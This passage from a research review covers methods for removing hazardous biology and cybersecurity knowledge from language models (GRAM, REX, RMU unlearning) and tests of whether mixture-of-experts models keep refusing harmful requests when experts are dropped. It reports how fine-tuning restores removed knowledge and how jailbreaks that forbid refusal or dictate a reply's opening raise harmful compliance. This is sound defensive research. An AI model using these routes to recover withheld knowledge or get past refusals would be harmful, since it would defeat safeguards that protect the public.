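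Adapters do nearly as well in these tests, so the case for GRAM depends on its other advantages. One is that its modules work together. The model was as good at virology with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four on. But adding all four adapters together made the model worse at every subject.

Four modules give sixteen possible profiles, and a developer would have to test each one. Roland and colleagues tested the profiles with no modules, one module and all four, but not the ten that combine two or three.

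A developer can also run a module at partial strength by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. The model's ability in the module's subject rose steadily with this number, and its general ability stayed the same.

### When half the labels are missing

GRAM also has an advantage when labels are incomplete. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data. For filtering and adapters, they treated the unlabelled text as general text. For GRAM, they switched on every module for the unlabelled text and trained all the weights on it.

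With all four subjects withheld, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. On general text, its ratio was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99.

Cloud and colleagues suggested that results like this come from an effect they call absorption. Labelled virology papers first train the virology module to recognise and predict virology terms. When the model then trains on an unlabelled virology paper, the module is on and already predicts many of those terms well. That leaves little error for the core block to correct, so the core block learns little from the paper, while the module keeps improving. In DEMix, by contrast, a paper without a virology label never reaches the virology expert, so another expert learns its content.

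Shilov and colleagues found some direct evidence for absorption in their model of English and Spanish stories. They turned off all masking and measured how strongly each story, in either language, would change the weights. Spanish stories would change the weights reserved for Spanish much more, relative to their size, than the other weights. But the separation was incomplete, because those other weights received updates of nearly the same size from Spanish as from English. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether absorption explains GRAM's result.

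The comparison also favours GRAM in some ways. A developer with half the labels could train a classifier on them and label the rest. Rathi and Radford found that even a weak classifier can filter well if it flags more text and the model has enough training compute. The test also removed labels regardless of content, whereas a real classifier would probably miss unusual documents, which might not resemble anything the module had learned.

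GRAM needed a different design here too, with modules about an eighth of their usual size, probably because half of the general text now ran with every module on, so deleting larger modules would have removed more general ability. Roland and colleagues measured only the version with every module off, so the results don't show how good the smaller modules were at their subjects.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

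The last experiment trained models of seven sizes, and larger models also received more text. Each model kept virology and withheld the other three subjects. GRAM and adapters stayed close to filtering at every size, and the compute ratio on withheld subjects fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models mostly learn general language, which they can learn from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to each subject and so lose more when that subject is missing.

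Larger models also recovered less under fine-tuning, but the design of the test explains part of this. The attacker had about half a million tokens per subject at every model size, which is about 22% of a subject's training text for the smallest model but only 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker's supply of virology papers wouldn't shrink relative to the developer's as models grew.

The results for 2 and 5 billion parameters come from single runs. At 5 billion, GRAM's score on virology, the subject it kept, was unexpectedly high. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they combined gradients. To save memory, training programs often split a large batch into pieces and add up the gradients before updating the weights. In the smaller GRAM models, this mixed gradients from general text into the modules' updates, which weakened what the modules learned. They compensated by showing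 these models the four subjects three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they stopped the mixing but kept the extra text on the four subjects.

A single run at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Stopping the mixing raised GRAM's score on the kept subject from 0.75 to 1.11, but barely changed its score on withheld subjects (from 0.70 to 0.69). The high score at 5 billion parameters therefore probably doesn't mean that GRAM gets better at keeping a subject as models grow.

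### Why deleting a module is not exact removal

When a developer deletes an expert from FlexOlmo without router tuning, the remaining weights are the same as if the expert's data had never existed. GRAM doesn't guarantee this. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the general weights as frozen while a module learns, but in the 800-million-parameter experiment p_as was 0.5, so the shared weights learned from about half of the batches on each withheld subject. Even with p_as set to 0, removal would be exact only if p_cr were also 0, because otherwise the core block would still adjust to the modules that run beside it on general text.

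GRAM can match filtering's scores even though its shared weights have learned from withheld text. In the stories test, it scored 0.77 on withheld topics with p_as at 0.3 and 0.69 with p_as at 0, compared with 0.78 for filtering. GRAM's core block was about 9% narrower than the filtered models' feedforward blocks, which may have made it slightly weaker and offset what the shared weights learned.

Adapters do better on this point because deleting one restores exactly the frozen model beneath it, which was trained only on general text, provided the labels were right.

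Removing a single document requires much finer control than four broad modules allow. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and made each article separately removable. Every layer has 500 feedforward neurons that run on all text and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article uses a fixed random set of 100 from the pool.

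Facts that appear in only one article tend to be stored in that article's set, where fewer other articles interfere with them. Facts that many articles share are stored in the common neurons. When the team switched off an article's set, the model mostly lost the facts found only in that article, much like a model retrained without it, and kept the shared ones. This suits a publisher who wants an article removed better than a developer who wants to withhold virology, because the basic facts of virology appear in many articles and would stay in the common neurons.

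### Overlapping subjects and untested steps

Shared knowledge is also a problem for GRAM and filtering. Cloud and colleagues point out that much of what someone needs to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A filter broad enough to remove it all could make a model useless for biologists. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can cleanly separate a hazardous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

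GRAM's modules also capture only part of what a model knows about their subjects. The general text in the experiments includes educational web pages, some of which presumably discuss viruses. This may partly explain why GRAM's ratios on withheld subjects are around 0.6 to 0.7, whereas Rathi and Radford's token filter, which removed medical words from all the text, reduced a similar measure to about 0.0001. The comparison is rough because the subjects and model sizes differ. Still, matching a filter that leaves out only specialist papers is a fairly weak test.

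A user could also supply the missing knowledge, for example by pasting virology papers into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as vulnerable to this as filtering is. Someone replying in the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work argues that removal would still help, because the user would need a lot of text and the developer could watch for it. The developer can do this only while hosting the model, not when users run downloaded copies.

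All of GRAM's results measure how well the models predict text. The test of Command A+'s code experts suggested that a model can predict text on a subject badly and still solve problems in it. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give useful results on tests of hazardous knowledge. GRAM's largest model might be large enough, but Roland and colleagues don't report such a test.

Nobody has tested how GRAM behaves after post-training. Teaching the model to follow instructions could spread a module's knowledge into the shared weights, or it could strengthen the separation between the two. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, but their models had no removable modules. Anthropic says that none of its production models uses GRAM and that it isn't sure any will.

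GRAM also has to be used from the start of pretraining, so it can't be applied to existing models. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses this by adding experts to an already trained MoE and applying selective gradient masking to them.

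## Moving hazardous knowledge out of a finished model

The usual way to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model is unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model no longer shows it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, published by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory in October 2026, proposes REX (relocating into removable experts) as an alternative for MoEs. REX adds new experts to a trained model, shifts hazardous knowledge into them, then deletes those experts before release. It still relies on unlearning for part of the removal.

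### The WMDP test

Most of this research uses WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a multiple-choice test of knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The published version has 3,668 questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%.

The researchers left out the most dangerous material and instead asked about its precursors, its components and closely related topics. They also held back 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. A model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public test is a reasonable substitute for the unpublished questions. They take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse. A high score doesn't show that a model could combine its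 knowledge into a workable plan.

### Unlearning and how it wears off

The same paper introduced RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). RMU trains a model on hazardous and ordinary text at once, with a loss that acts on the tokens' vectors at one early layer:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}\lVert h(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\lVert h(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

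Here h(t) is a token's vector in the model being changed, h₀(t) is its vector in the original model, and u is a fixed random direction. The first term pushes the vectors of hazardous tokens a distance c in that direction, which makes them unusable by later layers. The second term keeps the vectors of other tokens where they were. RMU updates weights in only three layers.

RMU lowered Mixtral-8x7B's biology score from 74.8 to 34.0 and its cybersecurity score from 52.0 to 30.8, while its MMLU score fell by only 1.1 points. However, the method also damaged knowledge that isn't hazardous. An early version lowered Zephyr-7B's score on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4 to 22.9.

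Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". When they trained an unlearned model further on cybersecurity text, its WMDP score recovered. They considered this outside their method's purpose, because a company that hosts its own model can apply unlearning just before serving it. A developer who publishes the weights can't stop others from training the model further.

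Even training on harmless text can bring removed knowledge back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes an experiment in which Deeb and Roger removed a model's knowledge of MMLU's business category, then restored it by fine-tuning on other subjects, such as chemistry. Chemistry text doesn't teach business, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The paper's own experiments suggest that text with similar sentence structure to the forgotten material matters more than text on the same topic. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that this relearning happens because training on one text also raises the probability of answers that contain the forgotten knowledge. However, its analysis covers only knowledge acquired in fine-tuning, and most models learn virology in pretraining.

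The Shanghai team compared REX with RMU and eight other unlearning methods. The simplest, gradient ascent, trains a model to predict hazardous text worse, and gradient difference adds ordinary training on general text to limit the damage:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}[\ell], \qquad L_{\text{GD}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{hazardous}}[\ell] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}[\ell]$$

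In these formulas, ℓ is the loss on a token. WGA and SatImp weight some tokens more than others, and CEU trains the model to predict any token except the correct one. NPO and SimNPO use a loss that has a lower bound. PDU flattens the model's predictions on hazardous text while keeping its loss on general text below a set limit.

Some of these methods destroy the model's general abilities. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen3.5's biology score to 25.0, but it also lowered its MMLU score to 28.1 and its GSM8K score to zero. The team excluded any method that left the model with less than half its original score on at least one of four general tests.

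### How REX fills and removes its experts

REX has five steps:

1. Run hazardous and general text through the model and record how often the router picks each expert on each. In every layer, select the eight experts with the largest difference between the two rates.
2. Add a copy of each selected expert, together with its row in the router. Weaken the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7.
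3. Train the model on both kinds of text, with limits on which experts may run and learn.
4. Delete the added experts, keeping a private copy, and apply RMU to a few early layers to clean up what remains.
5. Put the added experts back, fine-tune the whole model in the ordinary way, and delete them again to produce the public version.

The first step uses the difference between an expert's selection rates on hazardous and general tokens, so that it doesn't pick experts the router uses often for all text. An expert selected for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones has a difference of only 2 points, so one with rates of 12% and 1%, a difference of 11, is the better choice. Weakening the originals is a compromise between leaving them at full strength, where they would compete with their copies for the same tokens, and removing them, which would damage general ability.

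The third step combines selective gradient masking with a limit on routing:

| Training text | Experts that may run | Experts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Original and added | Added |
| General | Original only | Original |

The router learns from both kinds of text, while attention, embeddings and shared experts stay frozen. The original experts handle general text by themselves, and training does not reinforce the hazardous knowledge in them, so the team expects it to fade.

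The added experts must also attract the right tokens once training is over. REX therefore adds two penalties to the usual prediction loss. The first concerns z̄, the average share of routing weight that goes to the added experts:

$$6\max(0,\ 0.75-\bar z)\ \text{ for hazardous text}, \qquad \max(0,\ \bar z-0.02)\ \text{ for general text}$$

For Qwen3.5, the penalty applies when the added experts receive less than 75% of the weight on hazardous text or more than 2% on general text. If they receive 60% on hazardous text, for example, the penalty is 6 × (0.75 − 0.60) = 0.9.

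A small total share doesn't stop an added expert from being picked on general text. The second penalty therefore compares the highest score among the added experts, h_max, with the lowest score that would still get an original expert picked, s_K:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{general}}\left[\max\left(0,\ \delta - (s_K - h_{\max})\right)\right]$$

The margin δ is 0.1. If s_K is 2.00, an added expert with a score of 1.95 would not be picked, but it still gets a penalty of 0.05 because its score is that far above s_K − δ, which is 1.90.

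The term "relocating" fits some of this training only loosely. In four of the six settings, including biology on Qwen3.5, the team set the learning rate of the added experts to zero, so they remained copies of existing experts with a little random noise and gained no new knowledge. Training instead changed the original experts and where the router sent tokens.

The redirection worked well for biology, where the added experts' share of routing weight on hazardous text rose from 17–27% to 65–76%. For cybersecurity, which had far less training text, the share rose from 15–22% to 35–47%.

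### What each stage removes

The team applied REX to three MoEs: Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2, which have 256 routed experts per layer, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 128. They treated biology and cybersecurity separately. The table gives WMDP scores at each stage.

| Stage | Qwen3.5, biology | Intern-S2, biology | Gemma 4, biology | Qwen3.5, cyber | Intern-S2, cyber | Gemma 4, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
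| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 | 57.6 | 58.9 | 50.8 |
| Trained with added experts | 81.8 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 49.6 |
| Added experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
| Cleaned up with RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 28.2 | 26.3 | 29.4 |
| Added experts put back | 80.8 | 61.9 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 52.8 | 38.9 |
| Fine-tuned | 81.7 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 45.1 |
| Added experts deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 | 27.3 | 29.8 | 34.0 |

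The main result compares two versions of Qwen3.5 that differ only in whether they include the added experts. Removing the experts lowers the biology score from 80.8 to 32.4 and the MMLU score from 80.1 to 77.2. The original model scored 82.4 on MMLU, so the whole procedure up to this point lowers that score by 5.2 points, 2.9 of which come from removing the experts.

Much of the removal comes from the RMU cleanup. In Intern-S2, deleting the added experts lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3, and RMU then lowered it to 29.6. Applying the same RMU recipe to the original model, with no added experts, gave 33.3. Adding and then deleting experts therefore improved the result before fine-tuning by only 3.7 points on Intern-S2, compared with 9.2 on Qwen3.5 and 14.9 on Gemma 4.

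The team argues that the jump from 32.4 to 80.8 when the experts return shows that they store the knowledge. This is probably only partly true. Before the cleanup, deleting the same experts from Qwen3.5 lowered the score by only 18.9 points, and RMU didn't touch the private copies, so it can't have added knowledge to them. More likely, the rest of the model still holds a lot of biology knowledge, which RMU makes inaccessible by disrupting a few layers. When the added experts return, most biology tokens go through them and largely avoid the disrupted experts.

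The effect does depend on which experts are deleted, though. As a control, the team took Intern-S2 before cleanup and deleted eight random original experts per layer instead of the eight added ones. The biology score averaged 78.9 over five random draws, almost unchanged from 79.4, whereas deleting the added experts lowered it to 64.3. MMLU was about 82 either way. This shows that not every deletion of that size causes the drop, but the random experts were not matched for activity. Eight of 256 experts normally handle about 3% of the routing, while the added ones handle most of it on biology text. Deleting the eight original experts used most on biology text would have been a stricter control.

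The team also tested parts of the training step on Intern-S2. The score after deletion was 64.3 with the full method and 68.4 with gradient masking alone. Removing the two routing penalties raised the score to 70.2, while removing the rule that keeps the added experts idle on general text raised it to 65.9. The routing penalties appear to matter more than this rule, but each score comes from one training run.

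### Damage to neighbouring subjects

MMLU's average hides where the losses fall. Ten of its subjects, with 15% of the questions, concern biology and health:

| Model | Biology and health: original | After cleanup | Public version | Other subjects: original | After cleanup | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9 | 66.9 | 72.8 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 79.7 |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7 | 68.2 | 76.8 | 84.4 | 83.2 | 83.5 |
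| Gemma 4 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 73.1 | 70.3 | 71.2 |

Scores on ordinary biology and medicine fall by 20 to 22 points, and fine-tuning restores less than half of that. Removing cybersecurity knowledge lowers computer science scores by 15 to 23 points. A public version made this way would be noticeably worse for medical students and nurses, who far outnumber the people the removal is meant to stop.

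RMU alone did less damage to biology and health knowledge. Applied to the original Intern-S2, it left the score on those subjects at 85.8 while bringing the WMDP score close to chance. The team interprets this as RMU suppressing answers to the hazardous questions while leaving related knowledge intact, and sees REX's damage as a sign of deeper removal. That may be right, but a developer still has to decide whether deeper removal is worth losing so much harmless biology.

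### Fine-tuning before and after deletion

To see whether removal lasts, the team fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, after leaving out the life-science parts. They fine-tuned REX with the added experts in place and deleted them afterwards. As an ablation, they also fine-tuned the cleaned-up model without putting the experts back. WMDP scores before and after fine-tuning were:

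| Method | Qwen3.5, biology | Intern-S2, biology | Gemma 4, biology | Qwen3.5, cyber | Intern-S2, cyber | Gemma 4, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 44.1 → 78.3 | 37.4 → 82.0 | 29.2 → 60.8 | 27.5 → 40.6 | 35.7 → 51.2 | 26.8 → 35.7 |
| PDU | 47.8 → 81.8 | 54.8 → 82.7 | 69.4 → 78.5 | 42.4 → 45.5 | 27.8 → 40.1 | 25.1 → 35.5 |
| NPO | 76.4 → 76.0 | 76.9 → 77.6 | 65.0 → 67.8 | 41.9 → 49.4 | 41.4 → 50.6 | 44.1 → 46.5 |
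| REX, experts in place | 32.4 → 42.8 | 29.6 → 55.0 | 33.6 → 41.3 | 28.2 → 27.3 | 26.3 → 29.8 | 29.4 → 34.0 |
| REX, experts already deleted | 32.4 → 63.0 | 29.6 → 64.6 | 33.6 → 55.7 | 28.2 → 35.9 | 26.3 → 35.9 | 29.4 → 35.7 |

With its experts in place during fine-tuning, REX scored lowest in all six settings. It scored 20 to 33 points below the best surviving rival in biology and 1.5 to 13 points below in cybersecurity. Its result was weakest on Intern-S2, where the biology score climbed back to 55.0, about halfway to the original. NPO's biology scores hardly moved, mostly because it had removed so little knowledge.

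The last row matters most for an open-weight release, because anyone who downloads the public version has to train it without the added experts, as in that row. Qwen3.5's biology score there rose from 32.4 to 63.0 after training on text chosen to contain no life science. The team says removal must last partly because models are routinely fine-tuned after release, but they did not fine-tune the final public version any further.

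Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 ended at 63.0 and 64.6, almost exactly their scores before the RMU cleanup (62.9 and 64.3). Fine-tuning seems to have reversed the cleanup but not the effect of deleting the experts. Gemma 4 recovered less, reaching 55.7 compared with 70.2 before cleanup. REX still did better than the competing methods in biology, but its lead shrank to 5 to 13 points. In cybersecurity, it led by 4 to 5 points on two models and was level with PDU and RMU on Gemma 4.

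The final public version might behave differently from the model in the last row, because it has already been through one round of fine-tuning. Someone would have to test this. The team also didn't try to restore the knowledge by training on pathogen papers, as Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues did with their much smaller models. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) calls such relearning the most practically relevant threat to open-weight models, and warns developers against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee.

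The row with the experts in place is the relevant one for a company that hosts its model and does all the fine-tuning itself. But that comparison puts RMU at a disadvantage, because the company could fine-tune first and apply RMU last, as Li and colleagues intended. The team doesn't report results for that order. If RMU worked as well on a fine-tuned model as on the original, it would bring Intern-S2's biology score to about 37, well below REX's 55.0. A company using REX could also repeat the cleanup after the second deletion.

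It is also unclear why having the experts in place helps. The team's explanation is that the router sends hazardous tokens to the added experts, so whatever the model learns from those tokens is removed with the experts. But the fine-tuning text contained little biology. Another possibility, similar to absorption in GRAM, is that the model already predicts biological terms well with the experts back, so training would do little to repair the layers that RMU disrupted.

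REX does give a developer a good version for authorised users. After fine-tuning, the version with the added experts scored 2.3 to 6.0 points below the original model fine-tuned on the same text, a much smaller loss than that of Shilov and colleagues' masked model in biology. A hosting company could serve both versions from one copy, because blocking the added experts in the router gave nearly the same scores as deleting them in the two settings where the team tested both methods. The developer has to guard the deleted experts closely. In Qwen3.5 there are only eight of them for every 256 experts in the public model, and anyone who obtained them and their router rows could restore nearly the full biology score.

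### One set of experts for two subjects

The same laboratory used REX again in *Safin-1.5* (2026), on another model with 35 billion parameters. This time 16 added experts per layer held knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, so a single deletion removed both.

| Version | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6 | 58.3 | 82.3 |
| After deletion and cleanup | 36.2 | 29.5 | 78.9 |
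| Fine-tuned with experts in place, then deleted | 40.8 | 32.5 | 80.2 |
| Fine-tuned with experts already deleted | 64.0 | 41.8 | 80.7 |

The results closely match those for Qwen3.5, including biology's recovery to about 64 when the model is fine-tuned after deletion. The laboratory then safety-trained the full model and deleted the experts again, which left biology at 43.7 and cybersecurity at 33.2. The removal therefore survived a second update, but again only because the developer had the experts during training. Because the subjects share one set of experts, a developer also can't grant access to cybersecurity without granting access to biology.

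### What a multiple-choice score can miss

REX and the competing methods trained on the text collections that accompany WMDP. The biology collection includes the papers from which Li and colleagues wrote the test questions, so the test closely matches what the methods were trained to remove. Hazardous biology that those papers don't cover could remain in the model with little effect on the score.

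A model's score on multiple-choice questions can also differ greatly from how much it helps with open-ended requests. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that made a small Qwen3.5 model comply with 91.4% fewer open-ended hazardous requests, but lowered its WMDP cybersecurity score only from 49.3 to 48.0. The model had mostly learned to refuse, and kept the facts. REX could have the opposite problem, since WMDP doesn't measure refusals and a model that picks the wrong option might still give useful help over a long conversation. The REX paper reports no open-ended test of hazardous knowledge.

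## Checking whether safety behaviour survives when experts are dropped

A developer who drops experts to withhold virology needs to check both that the knowledge of virology is gone and that the smaller model still refuses harmful requests and otherwise behaves as the full model did. A model can pass either check and fail the other. For example, it might lose its knowledge of virology but write a phishing email that the full model would have refused to write, or it might refuse every question about viruses while the knowledge stays in its weights.

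Most of the evidence so far concerns knowledge rather than refusal. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, for example, compares methods on WMDP and four tests of general ability, none of which includes a request that a model should refuse. EMO and FlexOlmo are pretrained models that have not been trained to refuse. Nobody appears to have published a refusal test of a finished model that was trained to be modular and then run with only some of its experts. The closest result is that BAR scores lower on safety without its safety expert, but the versions with and without that expert were built separately.

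### Refusals when each token uses fewer experts

The closest evidence is *SafeStart*, in which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues studied reducing the number of active experts. They kept every expert in the model, so their results don't directly apply to dropping experts.

The test used 472 harmful requests from two public collections. A model received each request in three forms: on its own, with an instruction not to refuse, and with an instruction dictating how the answer should begin. The last two are jailbreaks, texts meant to get around refusals. A second run repeated the test with about two thirds as many experts per token. An automated judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled each reply safe or harmful. The table gives the full model's harmful compliance, which is the percentage of requests that drew a harmful reply. The brackets show the change in percentage points with fewer experts.

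| Model | Experts per token | Rescales weights to sum to a constant | Plain request | Told not to refuse | Opening dictated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | No | 7.6 (0.0) | 46.6 (+18.4) | 79.9 (+6.8) |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | No | 3.4 (−0.6) | 24.2 (+9.5) | 30.9 (+5.3) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | No | 12.3 (+3.4) | 43.6 (+6.6) | 45.3 (−2.3) |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | Yes | 8.7 (+0.8) | 41.7 (+0.8) | 58.5 (+6.8) |
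| gpt-oss-20b | 4 → 3 | Yes | 1.7 (−0.6) | 6.6 (−0.6) | 0.2 (0.0) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | Yes | 1.3 (0.0) | 10.0 (−4.2) | 5.5 (−3.6) |
| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | Yes | 37.3 (−4.9) | 86.9 (−5.3) | 91.7 (−0.6) |

When the jailbreak included an instruction not to refuse, harmful compliance rose significantly on the first three models, fell on Qwen3 and Moonlight, and didn't change significantly on the other two. The team later added two models, for nine in total, and these showed significant rises only when they lost more of their active experts. OLMoE's harmful compliance rose by 36.0 points when it ran with half its usual number of experts.

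The rise in harmful compliance hardly showed in accuracy tests. With two thirds of the experts, MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points and GSM8K scores by at most 3.5. A general loss of accuracy does not explain the rise either, since a 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE lost more accuracy than the version with fewer active experts, yet its harmful compliance was 8.5 points lower than the original's. This is only one model, but it is another reason for a developer to try quantization first.

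The comparison is paired, so each request serves as its own control. If b replies turn from safe to harmful and c turn from harmful to safe, the change among n requests is

$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}$$

After experts were removed from Qwen1.5-MoE, 101 of its 472 replies turned from safe to harmful. The net rise in harmful replies was 18.4 points, or 87 replies, so about 14 must have turned from harmful to safe. If removing experts had no effect, replies would turn in either direction about equally often, and a split of 101 to 14 would be practically impossible. Some replies change even when no experts are removed, because graphics processors don't reproduce batched calculations exactly. Two runs of the unchanged Qwen1.5-MoE disagreed on 20 requests, 9 in one direction and 11 in the other.

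The size of the effect also depends on the judge. Two people labelled 587 of the replies without knowing which version of the model had written them. By their labels, clearly harmful replies rose by 13.6 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, or 17.0 points with partial answers included. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, clearly harmful replies rose by 2.5 points, which could be chance. The problem on Qwen1.5-MoE is therefore well established, but the 6.6-point rise on DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends largely on how a judge treats partial answers.

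### Why the start of the reply matters

The first few words of a reply mostly determine whether the model refuses, because it generates each token based on the ones before it. A reply that opens with an apology usually continues with a refusal. Of the 101 replies that turned harmful on Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 differed from the full model's reply at the first token.

To confirm this, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used fewer experts only for the prompt and the first token, then switched to the full number for the rest. This alone reproduced 91% of the rise on Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% on OLMoE. They also found that the reduced model's internal vector had moved towards the values it takes for harmless prompts by the end of a harmful prompt.

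Their remedy, also called SafeStart, runs the usual number of experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then fewer after that. Most tokens in a long reply come later, so the method kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed at batch sizes 8 and 32. The team tested it on the original requests and on 889 new ones, and fixed the analysis for the new ones in advance. The table shows the change in harmful compliance compared with the full model, in percentage points.

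| Model | Original requests, fewer experts | With SafeStart | New requests, fewer experts | With SafeStart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +18.4 | −0.6 | +21.4 | +0.6 |
| OLMoE | +9.5 | +1.3 | +10.3 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +6.6 | +0.6 | +5.8 | +2.6 |

On the new requests, protecting eight tokens removed 90% of the combined rise, compared with 81% for protecting only the first.

SafeStart is weaker when a jailbreak moves the decision to refuse away from the first token. On Ling-lite, when the jailbreak set the opening of the response, harmful compliance rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and 6.8 without it. On DeepSeek-MoE-16B, the first token didn't account for the rise. Developers therefore still have to test refusals with SafeStart in place.

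### How dropped experts differ

A company that keeps the full model loaded and only blocks experts for some users could have the full model read the prompt and write the first eight tokens of the reply, then have the permitted subset write the rest. A developer who has deleted the experts can't do this. The method would save no memory, and the vectors stored for the prompt would carry some of what the withheld experts had computed. It seems to be untested.

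The cause of the problem may also differ between models. In models that don't rescale the chosen experts' weights, running fewer experts also lowers their total weight. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Lowering the total weight while keeping all the usual experts raised harmful compliance on all three affected models, but removing experts while keeping the total weight the same raised it only on Qwen1.5-MoE.

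Dropping experts moves the total weight in the opposite direction. In the example with experts A to D, dropping B raised it from 0.70 to 0.86, so a pruned model may avoid the effect seen in all three models. But dropping can remove the expert the router ranked first for a token, whereas active-expert reduction removes only the lowest-ranked of the chosen experts. Refusals could therefore survive dropping better or worse than they survive active-expert reduction.

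Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*. They compressed Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5, partly by pruning or merging experts, and varied the proportion of safety data. Pruning and merging were highly sensitive to that proportion, and one merging method, HC-SMoE, produced the least stable behaviour overall. Quantization was generally steadier, though it also changed behaviour. Some heavily pruned versions looked steadier on fairness benchmarks even though their replies to the same prompts differed more from the original model's. The findings cover two models, but one of them is Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose refusals had held up well when it ran fewer experts per token.

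If the calibration text decides which experts stay, it makes sense that the result is sensitive to safety data. Suppose a layer has 128 experts and runs eight for each token, so an average expert runs on 6.25% of tokens. Suppose also that one expert runs on 80% of the tokens in refusals and on nothing else. If refusals make up 1% of the calibration text, that expert runs on 0.8% of the tokens, and a method that ranks experts by how often they run will drop it. If refusals make up 10%, it runs on 8% and probably stays. The calibration text should therefore include both harmful requests and the full model's refusals, since prompts alone can miss the experts used to generate the replies.

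A general measure of drift is a poor substitute for a refusal test. Song and Zheng measured how far pruning moved their models' next-token predictions on eight kinds of text, including safety text that their calibration data didn't cover. They used reverse KL divergence, where p is the full model's probability for a token and q is the pruned model's:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_{\text{tokens}} q \ln\frac{q}{p}$$

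RAZOR drifted less than REAP in all four settings compared, counting all eight kinds of text together. But averaging over tokens can hide a large change in refusals. Suppose the full model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and an answer with probability 0.1, and pruning changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, so that the model begins an answer four times as often. The divergence at that token is 0.31 nats, but averaged over a 200-token reply that otherwise matches, it is less than 0.002.

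### Safety training designed for experts

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that safety abilities in MoEs concentrate in a few experts. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, instead find that refusal is spread unevenly across the model and conclude that routing statistics don't reliably locate it. So developers can't make pruning safe just by keeping the experts that run most often on harmful prompts.

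A full model that refuses reliably may still have a weakness that appears only when experts are missing. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed that safety training can succeed without correcting the experts responsible for unsafe answers. They call this an alignment shortcut. The router can create one by sending harmful requests to other experts.

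Suppose expert F has learned to refuse requests for weapons, but expert U still helps answer them. Safety training trains the router to rank F above U, and the full model passes every test. If the developer later drops F because it rarely runs on ordinary text, the router selects the next expert in its ranking, which could be U. Liang and colleagues instead retrain the experts that produce the unsafe behaviour and prevent the router from bypassing them. If this works as intended, dropping F would do less harm because U would also have learned to refuse.

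Another approach spreads safety behaviour over more experts. Sun and colleagues' method, *MESA*, assigns it to the experts that can take it on with the least loss of other abilities, then trains the router to use those experts. This protects against losing any one of them. It may protect less well against dropping three quarters of the model's experts, since a developer who keeps 32 of 128 without regard to safety would keep about a quarter of those that support safety behaviour.

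If a developer plans to serve subsets of experts, shared experts are a more natural place for safety training than routed ones, because every subset keeps them. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) trains low-rank adapters on the shared experts alone, using pairs of safe and unsafe replies. The adapters amount to 0.06 to 0.25% of the parameters in the four models tested. Neurons that matter for safety were 63 to 89% as dense in shared experts as in routed ones, but shared experts run on every token.

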